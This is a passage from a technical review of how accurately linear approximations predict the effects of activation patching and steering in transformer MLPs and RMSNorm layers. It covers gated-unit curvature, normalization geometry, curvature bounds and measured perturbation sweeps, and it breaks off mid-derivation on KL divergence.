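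The linear approximation holds over longer moves for a strongly active unit than for a weakly active one. When a and b are both large and equal, the unit's output is close to ab, and raising each by r gives a relative error of r/(2a + r), which stays below 10% while r is less than about 0.22a. If a and b are both 10, each can therefore rise by about 2.2, whereas the input to a strongly active plain neuron can rise by any amount with little error.

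Some MLPs without gates also grow quadratically. The Nemotron-3 architecture used in *Training nGPT* (2026) has plain MLPs with squared ReLU, max(0, z)², whose curvature is 2 at every positive input, so an active neuron never becomes linear. Some gated MLPs do not grow quadratically. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tests one called SiTU-GLU, in the style of the Kimi K3 model, which smoothly caps the gate at 4 and the value at 25. Their product can never exceed 100, so the output levels off when the input moves far enough.

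### When the products add up

The cross term Δa·Δb can be positive or negative. If a unit's gate weights and value weights are perpendicular, a random input change makes either sign equally likely, so the cross terms of many such units cancel even if their output weights agree. The squared changes in a plain layer would not cancel in that case. If the gate weights and value weights point the same way, Δa·Δb behaves like a square and is positive for every input direction that moves the unit.

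Shabalin and Piotrowski found the gate and value weights approximately perpendicular in the models they surveyed. If a unit's gate and value weights are perpendicular and equal in length, a change along either one alone gives no cross term. The cross term is largest in magnitude along their sum, where it is positive, and along their difference, where it is negative.

A strongly active unit is also most sensitive to changes along those directions. Its gradient is roughly the value times the gate weights plus the gate times the value weights, so it points along the sum or difference of the two weight vectors when the two activations are similar in size. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the average gradient directions of 300 neurons in three layers of Gemma 3 4B roughly matched this prediction at strong activations. They also found that individual neurons are often as interpretable as learned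 features at their strongest activations. So a researcher who patches or steers along the direction such a neuron detects is probably moving it along its most curved direction, and a test with random perturbations would greatly overestimate how accurate the linear approximation is there.

The most extreme known case comes from a few tokens, usually the first in the text, whose residual stream vectors contain values orders of magnitude above the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values in Llama 2 7B to one early MLP layer. For these tokens SiLU leaves the gate almost unchanged, so each coordinate k of the layer's output is approximately

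xᵀSₖx,

where the matrix Sₖ collects the products of gate and value weights from all the hidden units, each weighted by its effect on coordinate k. For a function of this form, the remainder is exactly dᵀSₖd, whatever the starting point.

In the few coordinates with extreme values, one eigenvalue of Sₖ was orders of magnitude larger than the others, and the units responsible had nearly parallel gate and value weights. The output in these coordinates is close to λ(s·x)², where λ is the large eigenvalue and s is its direction. A change of length r along s has a remainder of λr². For a random change of the same length, this eigenvalue contributes an average remainder of only λr²/4096, because the model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The extreme coordinates share nearly the same s, so their errors appear together. Most tokens have almost no component along s, and other coordinates had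 no dominant eigenvalue, so this behavior is specific to a particular direction in a particular layer and is not a general property of SwiGLU layers.

Training seems to make parallel weights more common. In *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) trained models in 8-bit arithmetic on up to 2 trillion tokens. They found that SwiGLU began to amplify extreme values only late in training, and linked this to growing alignment between its two sets of weights. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between these sets rises steadily during pretraining, and is higher in a Qwen model than in one with gated linear attention. Most neurons could still have nearly perpendicular weights, because the average can rise while remaining small, and a few neurons with parallel weights are enough to produce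 extreme outputs.

Large activations are not proof of a quadratic response, however. *Accurate INT8 Training Through Dynamic Block-Level Fallback* (2025) reports extreme activations of several hundred or several thousand in gated models, compared with at most 127 in models built like GPT-2, and attributes the difference to multiplication. But when Sun and colleagues trained otherwise matched 7B models, the largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU, 3,369 with a plain GELU layer, and 688 with a single linear layer in place of the MLP. A plain GELU layer can evidently produce values almost as extreme without multiplication, through aligned weights.

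### Jacobians measured in trained models

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, computed exact Jacobians for the SwiGLU MLP in each of the 28 layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose residual stream has 1,536 dimensions. They treated normalization separately, so the results describe changes to the normalized input. For each Jacobian they measured the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any direction, and the average squared stretch of a random direction, which is the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries divided by the number of dimensions.

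The spectral norm was above 1 in every layer, and the average squared stretch was above 1 in all but the first few. Both rose towards the end of the network. In a typical layer, a small change to the normalized input therefore produces a larger change in the MLP's output. Jaca and colleagues found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

They also estimated the average squared stretch from the overall size of the weights and the averages of φ(a)² and (φ′(a)b)² over the hidden units. This estimate omits every term that pairs two different units, yet it closely followed the exact value in most layers. It differed mainly in the second and third layers, where a few outlier tokens raised the measured average. A direct check showed that the terms from single units accounted for nearly all of the exact value through most of the network, although less reliably in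 the last few layers. For a random direction, the linear contributions of different units therefore behave as if they were mostly unrelated. This supports the cancellation assumed in the random-direction example, but only to first order, and does not establish that the second-order contributions also cancel.

A large Jacobian doesn't imply a short linear range either. The slope is in the denominator of the relative error, so a layer with a large Jacobian can be more linear than one with the same curvature and a small Jacobian. For example, if an open gated unit is treated as a simple product of a and b, its slopes are about ten times as large at a = b = 10 as at a = b = 1, and a and b can move ten times as far for the same relative error. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures exact Jacobians for whole transformer blocks. These alone don't determine the linear range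 either, and they also mix the MLP's response with attention.

An approximation can closely match an MLP's output and still have the wrong Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of MLPs in Gemma 3 4B with those of transcoders, which are trained to reproduce an MLP's output using a small number of active features. In layer 22, the cosine similarity between the two flattened Jacobians was only about 0.3. Almost all of this agreement came from transcoder features that closely matched a single neuron; the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Linear predictions from such a transcoder can therefore be wrong even for input changes too small for curvature to matter.

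### Where the hidden units operate

Estimating the second-order term in general would require knowing how each unit's gate and value are distributed and how far typical patches and steering vectors move them. Published measurements cover only parts of this. Wu and colleagues found that most SiLU inputs in LLaMA-2 are negative, but the curvature also depends on how negative they are, because it is high just below zero and almost zero far below it.

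*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* measures how much the most open gates contribute in two small SwiGLU models. In the model with 9 million parameters, gates above about 0.88 made up 2.7% of all gates, and their units produced 49% of the hidden units' total squared output. In the model with 30 million parameters, they made up 5.0% and produced 55%. If large models are similar, a small minority of nearly bilinear units produces much of an MLP's output. In that case, most units are closed or only partly open, and a large input change that opened them could add output that the approximation doesn't predict.

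Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted the joint distribution of the gate and linear value for one neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The neuron's output was usually close to zero, with rare large values in both directions. Nearly all the large outputs had a positive gate, and the linear value was positive about as often as negative. This balance of signs would help the gate curvature terms cancel across units, but one neuron is not enough to show how common it is.

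No published study appears to give the distribution of curvature across all the hidden units of an MLP in a current language model. For a particular input change, a researcher can measure the combined effect without it. If d is small enough for higher-order terms to be negligible, the layer's second-order term is

½[f(x + d) + f(x − d) − 2f(x)],

because the linear contributions of d and −d cancel. This takes three runs of the MLP and includes all the cancellation between its units, but only for that input and direction.

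## What normalization does to a large input change

The linear ranges worked out so far apply to changes in the vector an MLP reads. Patches and steering vectors usually change the residual stream one step earlier, before normalization. In most current models the MLP reads only a rescaled copy of the stream, and the block adds the MLP's output back to the unscaled original. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) gives this layout for the Qwen-2.5 models:

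output of the block = r + f(N(r)),

where r is the residual stream after the attention layer, N is RMSNorm and f is the MLP. The rescaling keeps the direction of r and discards almost all information about its length, so a large change to the stream can be a much smaller change to the MLP's input.

### The formula and its Jacobian

For a residual stream vector r with n entries, RMSNorm computes

N(r) = γ ⊙ r / √(‖r‖²/n + ε),

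where γ holds the learned gains and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is negligible and every gain is 1, N(r) is r rescaled to length √n, which is 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The Jacobian is then

(√n/‖r‖) (I − rrᵀ/‖r‖²),

with each row multiplied by its gain if the gains differ. The matrix in the second bracket deletes the part of an input change that lies along r and leaves the rest as it was. The factor in front divides what remains by the length of the stream.

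A move along r therefore has no first-order effect. For a move that lengthens r, this prediction is exact at any size, because multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its root mean square by the same number, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) points out. The prediction fails only when the move reverses r. Subtracting 2r from the stream flips the sign of the normalized vector, while the linear prediction is still no change. (The constant ε leaves a small response along r. According to Khemais's companion paper, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), it is nε/(‖r‖² + nε) of the response at right angles, or about a millionth when ε is 10⁻⁶ and the stream's root mean square is 1.)

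Dividing by ‖r‖ means that adding a vector of fixed length has less effect when the stream is longer. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the average length of the stream at five layers in each of three models. It grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. In Llama, the same vector would therefore change the MLP's input only about a ninth as much at the last of those layers as at the first. Length also varies between tokens. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) report in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the first token's vector in GPT-2 models is typically close to ten times as long as the others, so a steering vector added at every position barely affects the first token's normalized input.

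*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) may show a practical case of this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where steering vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 worked worse than those at neighbouring layers. Moving the layer-24 vector past the normalization at the start of layer 25 made it work as well as the layer-25 vector. The loss therefore occurs at the normalization step, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the stream's length from the effects of the deleted direction and the gains.

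Length still matters after the MLP has computed its output, because the block adds that output to the unscaled stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the same output can turn a short vector substantially and hardly turn a long one. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated direction from length in seven models. Classifiers trained to detect concepts such as sentiment did about equally well on normalized and raw vectors, and close to chance on length alone. But when they steered strongly, to a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the steering direction, making the steered vector 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The next normalization gives the same result for both lengths, so the difference must come from later additions to the stream, plausibly because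 each later output turns the longer vector less.

### A push at right angles

Suppose an intervention adds a vector of relative size c at right angles to r. The new stream is √(1 + c²) times as long as the old one, and normalization divides by this longer length. In units of √n, with all gains equal to 1, the components of the normalized vector are:

| | Before | After | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
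| Along the old vector | 1 | 1/√(1 + c²) | 1 |
| Along the push | 0 | c/√(1 + c²) | c |

The linear prediction misses two effects. The new component is smaller than predicted, and the old component shrinks although the prediction leaves it unchanged. Write s for √(1 + c²). The remainder then has length s − 1 and the true change has length √(2 − 2/s), which gives

relative error = √(s(s − 1)/2).

| Relative size c | Old component | New component | Relative error |
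|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.0995 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.981 | 0.196 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.894 | 118% |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.995 | 674% |

For small pushes, the relative error is about c/2. It passes 100% at c = 1.73, where predicting no change would be just as accurate.

The predicted vector, with components 1 and c, points in exactly the right direction, so its only error is in its length, which is s instead of 1. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) derives the same error, √n(s − 1), for the normalized output of certain linear-attention heads, where a large fixed component takes the place of r.

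Some published error limits look much smaller because they use a different denominator. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (Lei, 2026) proves that, for a push of size c in any direction, the remainder is at most 3c²/(1 − c)² of the length of the whole normalized vector. At c = 0.1 this limit is 3.7%, and the exact remainder for a right-angle push is 0.5%. The true change in the normalized vector at that size is a tenth of the vector's length, so 0.5% of the vector is 5% of the change.

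Shrinking the old component weakens the inputs the MLP's units were already receiving. For example, if a strongly active gated unit has gate and value weights that are both perpendicular to the push, the push adds nothing to either input, so the linear approximation predicts no change in the unit's output. But normalization shrinks both inputs by a factor of s, and since the unit roughly multiplies them, its output shrinks by a factor of about 1 + c², a loss of 20% at c = 0.5 and 50% at c = 1. A steering vector can therefore reduce a unit's output even if it doesn't overlap with the unit's weights.

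Normalization also shrinks the other coordinates of the stream when one coordinate is extremely large. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026), which studies video generators, derives that the other coordinates are scaled by 1/√(1 + A²/E), where A is the extreme value and E measures the energy of the rest. This is the same factor as the old component's 1/√(1 + c²), with c² = A²/E. At selected tokens, erasing the extreme value strengthened what the layers wrote to the stream, and amplifying it weakened their output progressively.

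### Patches and frozen scales

The change made by a patch usually isn't perpendicular to the old activation. If the old and new activations have equal length and cosine similarity q, the linear prediction of the normalized input has a relative error of √((1 − q)/2), half the patch's relative size. This error is 22% at a similarity of 0.9 and 50% at 0.5. The linear prediction is exact for the component perpendicular to the old activation, so all of the error comes from missing the decrease in the component along the old activation.

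Researchers often replace the full Jacobian with a frozen normalization, which divides the changed vector by the original scale. *Transforming Rank* (2026) uses a similar method in training, as a control. The frozen version has the same 1/‖r‖ factor in its derivative as the full Jacobian but doesn't remove the component along r. The two give identical predictions for a push perpendicular to r. Freezing is exact for a patch between vectors of equal length, because the scale stays the same. For a push along r, freezing wrongly predicts that the output changes more as the push grows, when the output doesn't change.

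Baroni and colleagues measured the error from freezing the scale of the last normalization in GPT-2 Small, just before the logits. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the scale frozen, then computed it exactly by subtracting the head's output and normalizing again. The average error was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Even a small change in scale can produce an error this large, because the frozen estimate omits the change in scale multiplied by the entire remaining logit, which can be much larger than one head's contribution.

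### Normalization and MLP curvature together

When the residual stream changes, the errors from normalization and the MLP combine, and the MLP's error may be larger. In the earlier example of 16,384 GELU neurons, the normalized input would have length 64, so the second-order term reaches 10% of the linear term at a relative size of 0.072 in a random direction, and at 0.0055 or 0.0041 in the two feature directions. Normalization alone doesn't reach a 10% error until c = 0.2. The example put every neuron at the most curved point of GELU, so a real layer should tolerate larger changes. In a feature direction, though, it would have to tolerate much larger ones before normalization became the tighter limit.

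Baroni and colleagues removed every normalization layer from GPT-2 Small, replacing each with a fixed linear map and fine-tuning the model to compensate. They compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 prompts, at the residual stream before each block. Attribution patching's estimates were no more accurate than in a model with normalization that had the same amount of fine-tuning. They conclude that other nonlinearities probably limit the method. Those include attention as well as the MLPs, so the result doesn't show that MLP curvature is responsible.

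### The limit of a very large push

As c grows, the old component approaches 0 and the new one approaches 1. A push at right angles to the stream needs a relative size of 0.98 to bring the stream to a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the push direction, 2.06 to reach 0.9, and 7.0 to reach 0.99. Increasing the push beyond that barely changes the MLP's normalized input.

If u is the push direction, scaled to length one, then as c grows the normalized input approaches √n γ ⊙ u and the MLP's output approaches the constant f(√n γ ⊙ u), which depends on the direction of the push but not on the original vector. Unless the first-order response is zero, the linear prediction of the change in output keeps growing in proportion to c, so its relative error has no upper limit.

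Normalization also limits every pre-activation. With gains of 1 and input weights of length 1, a neuron's pre-activation in a model with 4,096 dimensions cannot exceed 64, however much the residual stream changes. The output of an open gated unit therefore grows quadratically only over a limited range.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* extends the limit to a whole transformer. Attention and MLP layers all receive normalized inputs, so what they add to the stream stays bounded while the steering term αv grows with the coefficient α. If the steering vector is nonzero at every position, the final logits approach those obtained by normalizing v alone and passing it to the output layer, and the prompt's influence disappears. In the paper's experiments, cross-entropy rose as the coefficient moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large coefficients, as the theorem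 implies. The theorem doesn't give the coefficient at which the output levels off, and the output can rise and fall before that point, as a single normalized neuron's output can.

### A curvature bound from the weights

Normalization makes it possible to bound the combined curvature of RMSNorm and a SwiGLU MLP. Without it, a gated MLP's second derivative can grow with the length of its input. With it, the MLP's input has a maximum length of √n times the largest gain. Khemais uses this to derive

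‖H(r)‖ ≤ g²ρ² ‖G‖ ‖V‖ ‖W₂‖ (6 + 8s₁ + s₂√n g‖G‖).

Here H is the second derivative of f(N(r)), g is the largest gain in absolute value, and ρ is one divided by the stream's root mean square (with ε included). The norms of the gate, value and output matrices are spectral norms. The constants s₁ = 1.0998 and s₂ = 0.5 are SiLU's largest slope and curvature.

The bracket combines contributions from different parts of the calculation:

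| Part of the bracket | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| s₂√n g‖G‖ | The gate's curvature, multiplied by the linear value |
| 2s₁ | The gate and the value changing together |
| 6(1 + s₁) | The normalization's curvature, passed on by the MLP's slope |

The first two rows are the second-order terms of a gated unit, with the largest possible value in place of each factor. The third row needs the second derivative of the normalization. For changes p and q to the stream, with gains of 1 and ε negligible, Khemais's formula becomes

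−(√n/‖r‖³) [(r·q)p + (r·p)q + (p·q)r] + (3√n/‖r‖⁵) (r·p)(r·q)r.

If p and q are the same change, perpendicular to r and of relative size c, only the (p·q)r term is nonzero. Half of that term is a loss of c²/2 along r, which matches the first correction in the expansion of 1/√(1 + c²). The shortfall in the component along the change is third-order, so it doesn't appear here. If p and q both lie along r, all the terms cancel.

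Khemais bounds the size of this second derivative by 6gρ²/√n. With equal gains, the exact maximum is 1.15gρ²/√n, so this step alone loosens the bound by a factor of about five.

If the second derivative is bounded by Λ along the whole path, the integral formula for the remainder limits the error of the linear prediction to ½Λ‖d‖². The bound must use the largest value of ρ on the path, which occurs where the stream has its smallest norm. If the push is perpendicular to the stream, this is the starting point. A push that takes the stream close to zero makes both ρ and the bound very large.

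To test the algebra, Khemais estimated the second derivative numerically in five small transformers trained on a synthetic task, each with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. None of the 1,200 samples exceeded the bound, but the bound was 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature in the samples. The bound for normalization alone was only 13 to 16 times too large, so most of the overestimate comes from combining normalization with the MLP.

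The product of spectral norms is accurate only if one input direction gets the maximum stretch from both G and V, and the result then gets the maximum stretch from W₂. The derivation also bounds the length of an entry-by-entry product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, which is accurate only if a single hidden unit holds nearly all of both vectors. When the activity is spread over thousands of units, the true length is far smaller. The bound is therefore probably even looser in a large language model, although Khemais did not test the curvature bound on one.

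The bound shows that the remainder is second order, with a constant computable from the weights and the current residual stream. It also shows that a long stream does not by itself make the MLP's response more curved. The factor ρ² falls as the stream gets longer, so for a perpendicular push, the limit on the error depends on the push's size relative to the stream rather than its raw length.

The bound gives no usable radius, however. The safe distance is inversely proportional to the curvature constant, so any overestimate of the constant shrinks the radius by the same factor. If the sampled curvature allowed a relative size of 0.2, the bound would guarantee only 0.0003 at best and 0.00008 at worst. The true gap may be smaller than the sampled one, but nobody has shown that it is small enough for the bound to be useful in practice. The bound also covers absolute error, so converting it to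 relative error requires separately measuring the linear response in the chosen direction.

For large input changes, the bound becomes weaker than a trivial limit. With 64 dimensions, as in Khemais's small transformers, and all gains and spectral norms equal to 1, it limits the error to about 600c². The MLP's output then can't be longer than 64, so the true change in output can't exceed 128. The bound is larger than this when c is above 0.46.

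### LayerNorm and other arrangements

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes LayerNorm as removing the input's component along the all-ones direction and then normalizing what is left. The Jacobian, written out in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), therefore suppresses both the all-ones direction and the direction of the centered input. Adding the same value to every entry has no effect on LayerNorm's output, however large the value, whereas RMSNorm treats this change like any other.

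The right-angle formulas also hold for LayerNorm if the centered push is at a right angle to the centered stream and c is the length of the centered push divided by the length of the centered stream. The limit depends only on the centered push. LayerNorm's added offset doesn't affect these results because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

General bounds can be loose for LayerNorm too. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) bounds its first and second derivatives. For a single centered vector with 4,096 entries and gains of 1, the first-derivative bound is 65 times the exact maximum stretch, which is one divided by the vector's standard deviation.

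Some models don't normalize the MLP's input. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a design that normalizes the outputs of the attention and MLP layers instead, and *Olmo 3* (2025) largely keeps OLMo 2's architecture. In such a model, a push to the stream reaches the MLP at full size, and pre-activations can keep growing with it. A push large enough, relative to the stream, to nearly saturate the MLP's input in Llama or Qwen therefore doesn't saturate it in OLMo 2. Normalizing the MLP's output still limits how much the MLP can add to the stream.

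## Measured responses as the intervention grows

Calculating the error in a linear prediction requires assumptions about where a layer's neurons operate and how a change lines up with their weights. Experimenters can avoid these assumptions by measuring the error directly. They change the input, run the model, and compare the result with the prediction, then repeat this with larger changes.

### How to measure the error

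The experimenter picks an input x and a direction u of length one. Running the layer at x gives f(x), and automatic differentiation can compute the Jacobian-vector product J(x)u in the same forward pass. This avoids building the full Jacobian, which has almost 17 million entries in a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. The linear prediction for a change of length s is sJ(x)u, so the same product works for every size. The experimenter then runs the layer at x + su for a range of sizes and computes the relative error at each one.

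When s is small, the error should be roughly proportional to s. If the error levels off at a constant instead, either the derivative is wrong or the first-order response is close to zero. If the error rises as s shrinks, the cause is usually rounding.

Rounding matters because the calculation subtracts two nearly equal outputs. In the 16-bit format FP16, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. When Jaca and colleagues shrank a perturbation in a model running in FP16, the resulting change in activations stopped shrinking at about 0.0005.

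Suppose a layer's true relative error is half the relative size c of the input change, as it is for a perpendicular push through RMSNorm, and rounding adds about 0.0003/c. The measured error is then 5.3% at c = 0.1 and falls to a minimum of 2.4% near c = 0.024. It rises back to 30% at c = 0.001, even though the linear prediction is almost exact there. In 32-bit arithmetic, representable numbers are about 8,000 times closer together, so the experimenter can test much smaller changes.

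This procedure would be easy to run on a single MLP, but none of the sweeps described below tests a recent language model's MLP on its own. Patrawala and colleagues come closest by testing a whole layer. The other sweeps change the residual stream at one point and measure the effect several layers later, often at the model's output. The MLP-only tests don't vary the size of the change. Farnik and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from one feature at a time in Pythia's ungated MLPs, and Jaca and colleagues computed exact Jacobians of SwiGLU MLPs without testing them on finite changes.

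### A layer that partly undoes the previous one

Patrawala and colleagues studied the vector that each layer, attention and MLP together, adds to the residual stream, which they call the layer's contribution. Over about 100,000 tokens of text, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs, so each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively correlated. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Phi.

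A similarity of −0.2 is large for vectors with 4,096 entries, because the similarity between independent random vectors of that size has a standard deviation of only 0.016. Real contributions use fewer directions, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared adjacent layers on different tokens, where the standard deviation was 0.033. They counted a similarity below −0.1 as a correction, a threshold of about three standard deviations by this stricter comparison.

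Models learn this behaviour during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of its training, but it had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger. OLMo 2 also has it, although its MLPs take the residual stream as input without normalizing it first, so input normalization alone can't explain it. MLPs appear to do most of the correcting. Their outputs tend to oppose those of the preceding attention and MLP layers, whereas the outputs of different attention layers tend to agree.

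The number of corrections depends on the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline had about 12 corrections on average across the layers, the word "sustainability" had about 8, and the token that marks the start of the text had none. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that one layer produces several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context.

Opposing contributions could have a common cause, so the experiment also changed the earlier layer's contribution directly. It multiplied this contribution, a, by 1 + α, with α between −1 and 1, and measured the cosine similarity between a and the next layer's contribution. As α rose, the similarity became more negative, nearly linearly. At α = −1, which removes the earlier contribution, the similarity became positive in some layers, especially early ones, so the next layer partly restored what was missing.

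A straight line in this plot is weak evidence of a linear response, because cosine similarity is largely unaffected by changes in the output at right angles to a. The Jacobian check is a better test, since it compares whole vectors. Patrawala and colleagues randomly sampled 46 Jacobians from the cases with a correction and set the input change to αa, with α from −0.5 to 0.5. They calculated relative error by dividing the length of the remainder by the length of the true change in the layer's contribution. For values of α within 0.1 of zero, the error was consistently around 5%. The values of α they list are 0.1 apart, so this figure presumably describes the points at ±0.1.

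They judged the Jacobian a good approximation over the whole sweep, but didn't report the error at either end. If the error grew in proportion to the change, 5% at α = 0.1 would become 25% at α = 0.5. The size of the change relative to the residual stream is also unclear. If a were a fifth as long as the stream and nearly perpendicular to it, the change at α = 0.1 would be only 0.02 times the stream's length. Normalization would then cause an error of about 1% in the layer's normalized input, so most of the 5% would have to come from attention, the MLP or rounding.

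To find which parts of a change the next layer cancels, Patrawala and colleagues used the symmetric part of the Jacobian, S = ½(J + Jᵀ). For any change d, the products d·Jd and d·Sd are equal, so S determines whether the first-order response points along d or against it. If d is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue −1, the layer's response along d exactly cancels a small change in that direction, although the layer may also write in other directions.

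They examined the 50 eigenvectors that accounted for the most of a, in 50 cases with a correction and 50 without. With a correction, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer cancels some parts of the contribution and reinforces others. Without a correction, the eigenvalues clustered around zero. Applying these eigenvalues to the whole contribution means extrapolating from α = 0 to α = −1, twice as far as the Jacobian check covered.

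The correction weakens when the earlier contribution becomes very large. The paper's main text gives the threshold as twice the normal contribution, but its appendix gives α > 2, which is three times the normal contribution. The threshold is approximate because it is based on five random curves per layer, with some outliers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the mechanism saturates. In models that normalize the layer's input, the normalization itself would cause some saturation once the earlier contribution dominates the stream.

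### Small changes sent through many layers

In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) added vectors to the residual stream of GPT-2 models and measured the difference between two logits. In their main example, the prompt is a list of capital cities that ends with "The capital of Spain is", and the logits are those for "Madrid" and "London". They estimated the slope from small interventions, then compared the true effect of larger ones with the linear prediction. The gap between the true and predicted changes, divided by the predicted change, was mostly below 0.20 over the range they plotted. As a fraction of the true change, a value of 0.20 is an error of 17% if the true change is larger than predicted and 25% if it is smaller.

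They also added two directions at once and checked whether the effects summed. This test is useful for gated MLPs because it can reveal the cross term between gate and value. The discrepancy, measured here as a fraction of the two separate effects' combined size, was again mostly below 0.20, even though the joint change was about 1.4 times as long as either change alone.

These sweeps used one token position after layer 7. At other positions and layers, the results ranged from almost exactly linear to strongly nonlinear, and some large relative errors arose only because the true change was close to zero. The paper doesn't give the size of the added vectors relative to the residual stream. Measuring a single logit difference misses any error that affects both logits equally or affects only other tokens.

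They also tested whether linear predictions can be chained. They computed the first-order response at an intermediate layer, added it to an unperturbed run at that layer, and compared the later layers with those of the original perturbed run. If they had added the full measured change at every token, the two runs would have matched exactly, even in a highly nonlinear network. The mismatch was smallest at intermediate perturbation sizes. It rose for large perturbations, where the response was no longer linear, and for very small ones, which were hard to measure reliably.

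Jaca and colleagues slightly perturbed the embedding of a single token in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and measured the length of the whole resulting change, instead of one output, through the network. The change grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly constant through the middle layers, and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its length was proportional to the initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. A linear response has an exponent of 1. Over a tenfold range of initial sizes, this difference makes the largest response only 1.6% smaller than it would be under exact proportionality.

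The relative error of the linear prediction could still be much larger than 1.6%, because an error at right angles to the predicted change hardly affects the measured length of the change. Such an error, if 10% as long as the prediction, would add only 0.5% to that length. The perturbations were also close to the smallest that FP16 allows, with sizes of 0.00025 to 0.0005 in the paper's text-generation experiments. The result therefore supports a linear response to very small changes, but doesn't extend to patches or steering vectors.

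In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that whether a perturbation grows or shrinks in later layers can depend on its size. They added random noise to the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B and, at each later layer, divided the length of the resulting change by the length of the stream. Noise with a relative size of 0.01, about as large as the change from pruning a layer's weights, grew when added in early layers but shrank when added in middle or late layers. Noise with a relative size of 0.0001 grew from every starting layer they show.

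If the network were linear over this range, noise 100 times larger would have 100 times the effect at every later layer. Jing and colleagues conclude that only the smaller noise stays in the linear range. In their account, the layers' Jacobians amplify the smaller noise, while the larger noise engages the nonlinear parts of the network, which pull the activations back towards the values they would have without noise.

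The shrinking alone is not evidence of nonlinearity, because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so a change that later layers carry along becomes a smaller fraction of it. The argument therefore depends on the contrast with the smaller noise, and that noise may be too small to measure in FP16, which Jing and colleagues report using. Neighbouring FP16 numbers differ by 0.05% to 0.1% of their value, but noise of relative size 0.0001 changes a typical entry by only about 0.01%. Rounding could erase much of this noise at the start and then add new differences at every layer, which would look like the original noise growing.

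Jing and colleagues argue that numerical artifacts can't be the cause because the behaviour changes gradually as the noise grows, but the effect of rounding would also fade gradually. Repeating the experiment in 32-bit arithmetic would settle the question.

The expected curvature doesn't settle the question either. Normalization causes an error of only 0.5% for a perpendicular change of relative size 0.01. In the earlier example with 16,384 GELU neurons, the second-order term for a random direction would be about 1.4% of the linear term at that size. Errors this small would have to build up over many layers to turn growth into shrinkage. But ordinary tokens may have received more than 1% noise, because Jing and colleagues scaled the noise to the combined length of all the token vectors, and a few tokens in Llama 2 7B have extremely long vectors.

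### Activation plateaus

Experiments with much larger changes have found that a model's output can stay almost constant and then change abruptly. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) perturbed the residual stream of GPT-2 Small before its second block, at the last token of short text excerpts. They used KL divergence to measure how far this moved the next-token probabilities. In one version, they rotated the activation in a random direction while keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached 40°, which moves the activation by 0.68 times its length.

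Heimersheim and Mendel call the flat region around a real activation a plateau. When they started from a random vector instead, the divergence rose immediately. They had matched the mean and covariance of these random vectors to those of real activations, so an obviously unrealistic starting point does not explain the difference.

A linear approximation taken on a plateau can greatly underestimate the effect of moving past it. Suppose that moving from one activation to another produces 10% of the total output change over the first 40% of the distance and the other 90% over the rest. A derivative taken at the start predicts only 25% of the total change for the full move, a relative error of at least 75%. Linear approximations fail in a similar way when a neuron starts well below its threshold and then switches on.

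### Why KL divergence looks flat near zero

A plateau in KL divergence is weak evidence of nonlinearity, because this measure starts flat even when the logits respond exactly linearly. Let p be the original next-token probabilities, and suppose that an intervention of size t changes each token's logit by tδ, where δ differs between tokens. The divergence of the new prediction from the original one is

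KL = log E[e^(tδ)] − tE[δ] ≈ ½t² Var(δ).

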